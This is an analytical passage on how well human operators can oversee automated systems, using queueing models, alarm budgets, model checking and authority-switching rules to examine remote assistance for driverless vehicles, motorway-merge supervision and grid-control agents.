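Suppose each machine sends one request an hour and each request takes two minutes on average. An operator with *n* machines is then busy *n*/30 of the time. For the last column below, suppose also that a machine can safely wait 10 minutes and that the operator still fails on 40% of the requests answered in time.

| Machines | Operator busy | Mean wait | Requests waiting over 10 min | Algorithm failures left uncorrected |
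|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 min | 1% | 41% |
| 20 | 67% | 4 min | 13% | 48% |
| 25 | 83% | 10 min | 36% | 62% |
| 28 | 93% | 28 min | 67% | 80% |

Going from 20 machines to 25 increases the workload by a quarter but more than doubles the wait. At 30 machines, the queue grows without limit. A manager who looked only at how busy the operator was might overestimate the margin left at 25 machines.

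Sharing requests among several operators greatly shortens waits. Five operators who jointly serve 100 machines are each as busy as one operator with 20, but the mean wait falls from four minutes to about 24 seconds, because a request waits only when all five are busy. This advantage disappears when a shared cause makes many machines need help at the same time. If all 100 send a request at once, as could happen in a power cut, and each request takes exactly two minutes to handle, the average wait is 19 minutes and the longest is 38.

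How much an operator's delay matters depends on what the machine does in the meantime. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe if no remote specialist responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. A late response then delays the truck without making it less safe, as long as the truck has detected that it needs help and has somewhere to stop.

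Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Markey confirms the staffing figures given in the first section, or about 43 vehicles per remote agent on duty. The ratio may have changed since. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 3,800, but wrongly treats the 70 agents on duty as Waymo's entire remote staff. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40-hour weeks.

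The ratio is weak evidence of how much the cars rely on people. Seventy agents provide 11,760 hours of work a week, during which the fleet completes about 400,000 trips. If an answer took 30 seconds, the agents could give at most 1.4 million answers a week, or 3.5 per trip, and the true number could be anywhere below that. The letter states that an exchange typically lasts seconds and that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, so it has the data for a proper queueing analysis but has not published them.

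### Requests that cannot wait

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) calculates how many remote supervisors a fleet would need if a person had to take control of every potentially dangerous merge onto a motorway. It identifies these merges with a simple form of reachability analysis. A vehicle with speed *v* and maximum acceleration *a* can travel at most *vt* + *at*²/2 in *t* seconds, so a supervisor takes over if the merging car and a car on the motorway could both reach the merge point within that time. The paper sets *t* at 5 to 8 seconds, based on an earlier study of how long people need to take control.

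A request that finds every supervisor busy goes unanswered. If supervisors spend an average of *m* minutes on each merge and λ requests arrive per minute, the average demand is *A* = λ*m* supervisors. With *k* supervisors on duty, the share of requests that go unanswered is

*P*ₖ = (*A*ᵏ / *k*!) / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᵏ/*k*!)

For example, 600 dangerous merges an hour at 30 seconds each would keep five supervisors busy on average. The table shows how many extra supervisors the system needs to cover random peaks, and what happens if demand triples.

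| Supervisors on duty | Unanswered, average demand of 5 | Unanswered, average demand of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 41% |
| 15 | 0.016% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.00003% | 4.6% |

Hickert and colleagues worry that their model of supervision times is unrealistic because it allows some merges to take almost no time. This does not affect the result of this formula, which depends only on the average time. The assumption that requests arrive independently is a more serious problem. Heavy rain could make many merges dangerous at once, and a team that misses almost no requests on an ordinary day could then miss one in 20.

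The main finding is that cooperation between automated cars reduces requests to supervisors. A larger fleet needs more supervisors if the cars can't communicate, but a cooperating car already on the motorway can slow down and hold back the human drivers behind it while another car merges. In an example with five cooperating cars on a ring road, this lowers the chance that a given human driver triggers a request from 10% to 7.8%. The chance falls further if human drivers tend to bunch up behind the automated cars. With 30% of vehicles automated and cooperating, the supervisors covered 99.9999% of requests in the calculation.

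That figure measures only whether a supervisor was available. If available supervisors failed in 1 merge in 1,000, a million requests would produce about 1,000 supervisor errors and one failure because nobody was available. Hickert and colleagues acknowledge that safety ultimately depends on human performance, but did not test any supervisors. Their result is better evidence that the number of requests can be reduced than that the remaining requests would be handled safely.

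### An operator with an attention budget

Grid operators have more time, but an assistant that constantly asks for help is little use to them. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, describe a competition in which learned agents ran a simulated grid and could send an alarm when they expected to fail. The organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget:

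- Each alarm costs 1 point, and an agent with less than 1 point cannot send one.
- The budget recovers by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3.
- An alarm is valid if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, ideally 35 minutes before.

An agent can send three alarms in a row, but must then wait about 16 hours before sending another. It loses 200 points for a blackout without a valid alarm and earns 100 for avoiding the blackout.

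The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 test weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before 5 of its 8 blackouts, and the runner-up before 4 of 8. With so few blackouts, the winner's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, so most alarms did not precede a blackout. Some of those may still have been reasonable, because the agent might have rescued a grid that was in danger.

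The alarms also gave the operator little help in deciding where to look. Marot and colleagues state that the score falls in proportion to the timing error, but the published scores fit a formula in which the score falls with the square of that error and a third is deducted for the wrong region. If the scores were calculated that way, only one of the nine valid alarms identified the right region out of three, which is no better than guessing.

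An operator is a less effective safeguard when the algorithm fails without warning. If only 5 in 8 failures produce a usable alarm, and the operator fails in 40% of those cases, then 3/8 + 5/8 × 0.4, or about 63%, of the algorithm's failures go uncorrected. The joint rate in the earlier example rises from 4 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000.

Better algorithms may fail in ways that are harder to predict. In a separate test, Marot and colleagues added a simple alarm rule to an agent that did nothing and to an expert agent that searched for good actions. The rule gave successful alarms in 14 of 24 scenarios for the passive agent and 10 of 24 for the expert. An improved rule raised these to 21 and 13. The passive agent failed for obvious reasons, such as an overload after losing a line, while the expert solved the obvious problems and failed for more complicated reasons. A lower P(algorithm fails)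 can therefore come with a higher probability that the operator fails when the algorithm does, so engineers need to measure the operator again after a major update.

### Checking a model of the operator

*Probabilistic model checking* combines worst-case analysis of the machine with probabilities for the person. The analyst describes the system as a set of states, such as "controller has failed, operator inattentive", with a probability for each transition. Choices that have no known probability, such as when a disturbance occurs, remain open. A program then calculates the highest probability of reaching a failure:

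*p*(*x*) = max over *c* of Σ *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) × *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of eventually failing from state *x*, *c* is the open choice, and the sum covers every possible next state *y*. The value of *p* is 1 in a failed state and 0 in a state from which failure is impossible.

Suppose an attentive operator has a 5% chance of losing attention each minute, and an inattentive one has a 20% chance of regaining it. In the long run the operator is inattentive 20% of the time. An attentive operator misses 5% of controller failures, and an inattentive one misses 60%. If failures occur at random, the operator misses 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16% of them. With one failure every 1,000 minutes on average, the chance of missing at least one during an eight-hour shift is about 7%.

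If the analyst assumes that a failure occurs at the worst possible moment, when the operator is inattentive, the chance of missing it rises from 16% to 60%. This is too pessimistic for failures that occur independently of the operator's attention, but it may be about right if a long quiet period both makes the operator less attentive and hides a developing fault.

Although the arithmetic is exact, the probabilities used in it may be wrong. For example, if the operator is inattentive 40% of the time instead of 20%, the share of random failures missed rises from 16% to 27%.

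Some formal analyses leave out human error. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) models a pilot and a software copilot in an air taxi. When the copilot reports that a position sensor is unreliable, the pilot can agree or disagree. The researchers proved that the aircraft keeps using the sensor if the pilot disagrees. Their proof assumes that the pilot always responds to the report, and they left late or missing responses to future work. The analysis helped them find mistakes in the design, but it can't estimate how often the team would fail because it sets the probability of a missing response to zero.

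### When control should change hands

Another group of models calculates when the human should take control. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, assign a cost to every future state under each controller. Let *D* be the expected future cost if the machine keeps control minus the cost if the human has it. An override costs *h*, for instance in mental effort, and succeeds with probability *p*. It is worthwhile if the expected saving covers the cost:

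*pD* ≥ *h*, or *D* ≥ *h*/*p*

With *h* = 2, the human should override once *D* reaches 2.5 if *p* = 0.8, or 10 if *p* = 0.2. The machine can also agree to hand over control, which carries a further penalty of *r* but always succeeds. The published rule is to leave the machine in control if *D* is below *h*/*p*, to override if *D* is between *h*/*p* and *r*/(1 − *p*), and otherwise to hand over by agreement.

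The rule appears to omit a comparison, because its proof weighs leaving the machine in control against an override but not against an agreed handover. Suppose *h* = 2, *r* = 3, *p* = 0.2 and *D* = 8. Because 8 is less than 10, the rule leaves the machine in control. An agreed handover would add a loss of 2 + 3 = 5 but avoid a loss of 8. The omission matters when *p* is low, which is when the machine's requests for help are most needed. Comparing all three options directly would fix this.

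The meaning of *p* is also unsettled. In the paper above, it is the likelihood that the human uses the power to override, which depends on trust and workload. The companion paper, *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), defines it as the probability that an attempt to override succeeds, which depends on factors such as interface delays. The equations are the same, but measuring *p* requires completely different experiments under each definition. The cost *h* also fits the companion paper's definition better, because the human incurs it whether or not control changes hands, while someone who never tries to intervene would not incur it.

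In a simulation of a drone holding its altitude, with another control program standing in for the human, the switching rule had a lower total cost than leaving either the simulated human or the machine permanently in control.

### Where the human numbers came from

Most of these methods use human parameters that nobody has measured in the system under study.

| Analysis | Human quantity | Source |
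|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 model | Time to recognise a risk and brake | Data on drivers |
| Waymo's NIEON model | Response time in a conflict | Fitted to recorded crashes and near-crashes |
| Wheelchair study by Cubuktepe and colleagues | Probability of each command | Fitted to five participants |
| Merging cars | Time to take control and supervise a merge | Earlier studies, no supervisors tested |
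| Grid competition | Attention budget and useful warning time | Chosen by the organisers, no operators tested |
| Pilot and software copilot | Response to every sensor report | Assumed |
| Authority switching | Cost and probability of an override | Set by the researchers, no people tested |

An assumed value does little harm if the result barely depends on it, which analysts can check by varying the value. Hickert and colleagues estimate that supervising a merge takes 15 to 60 seconds. In the example with 600 requests an hour and 20 supervisors, raising the average supervision time from 30 to 60 seconds increases the share of unanswered requests from 0.00003% to 0.19%, a factor of about 7,000. Timing a few dozen supervisors in a simulator would therefore improve the estimate far more than refining the queueing model.
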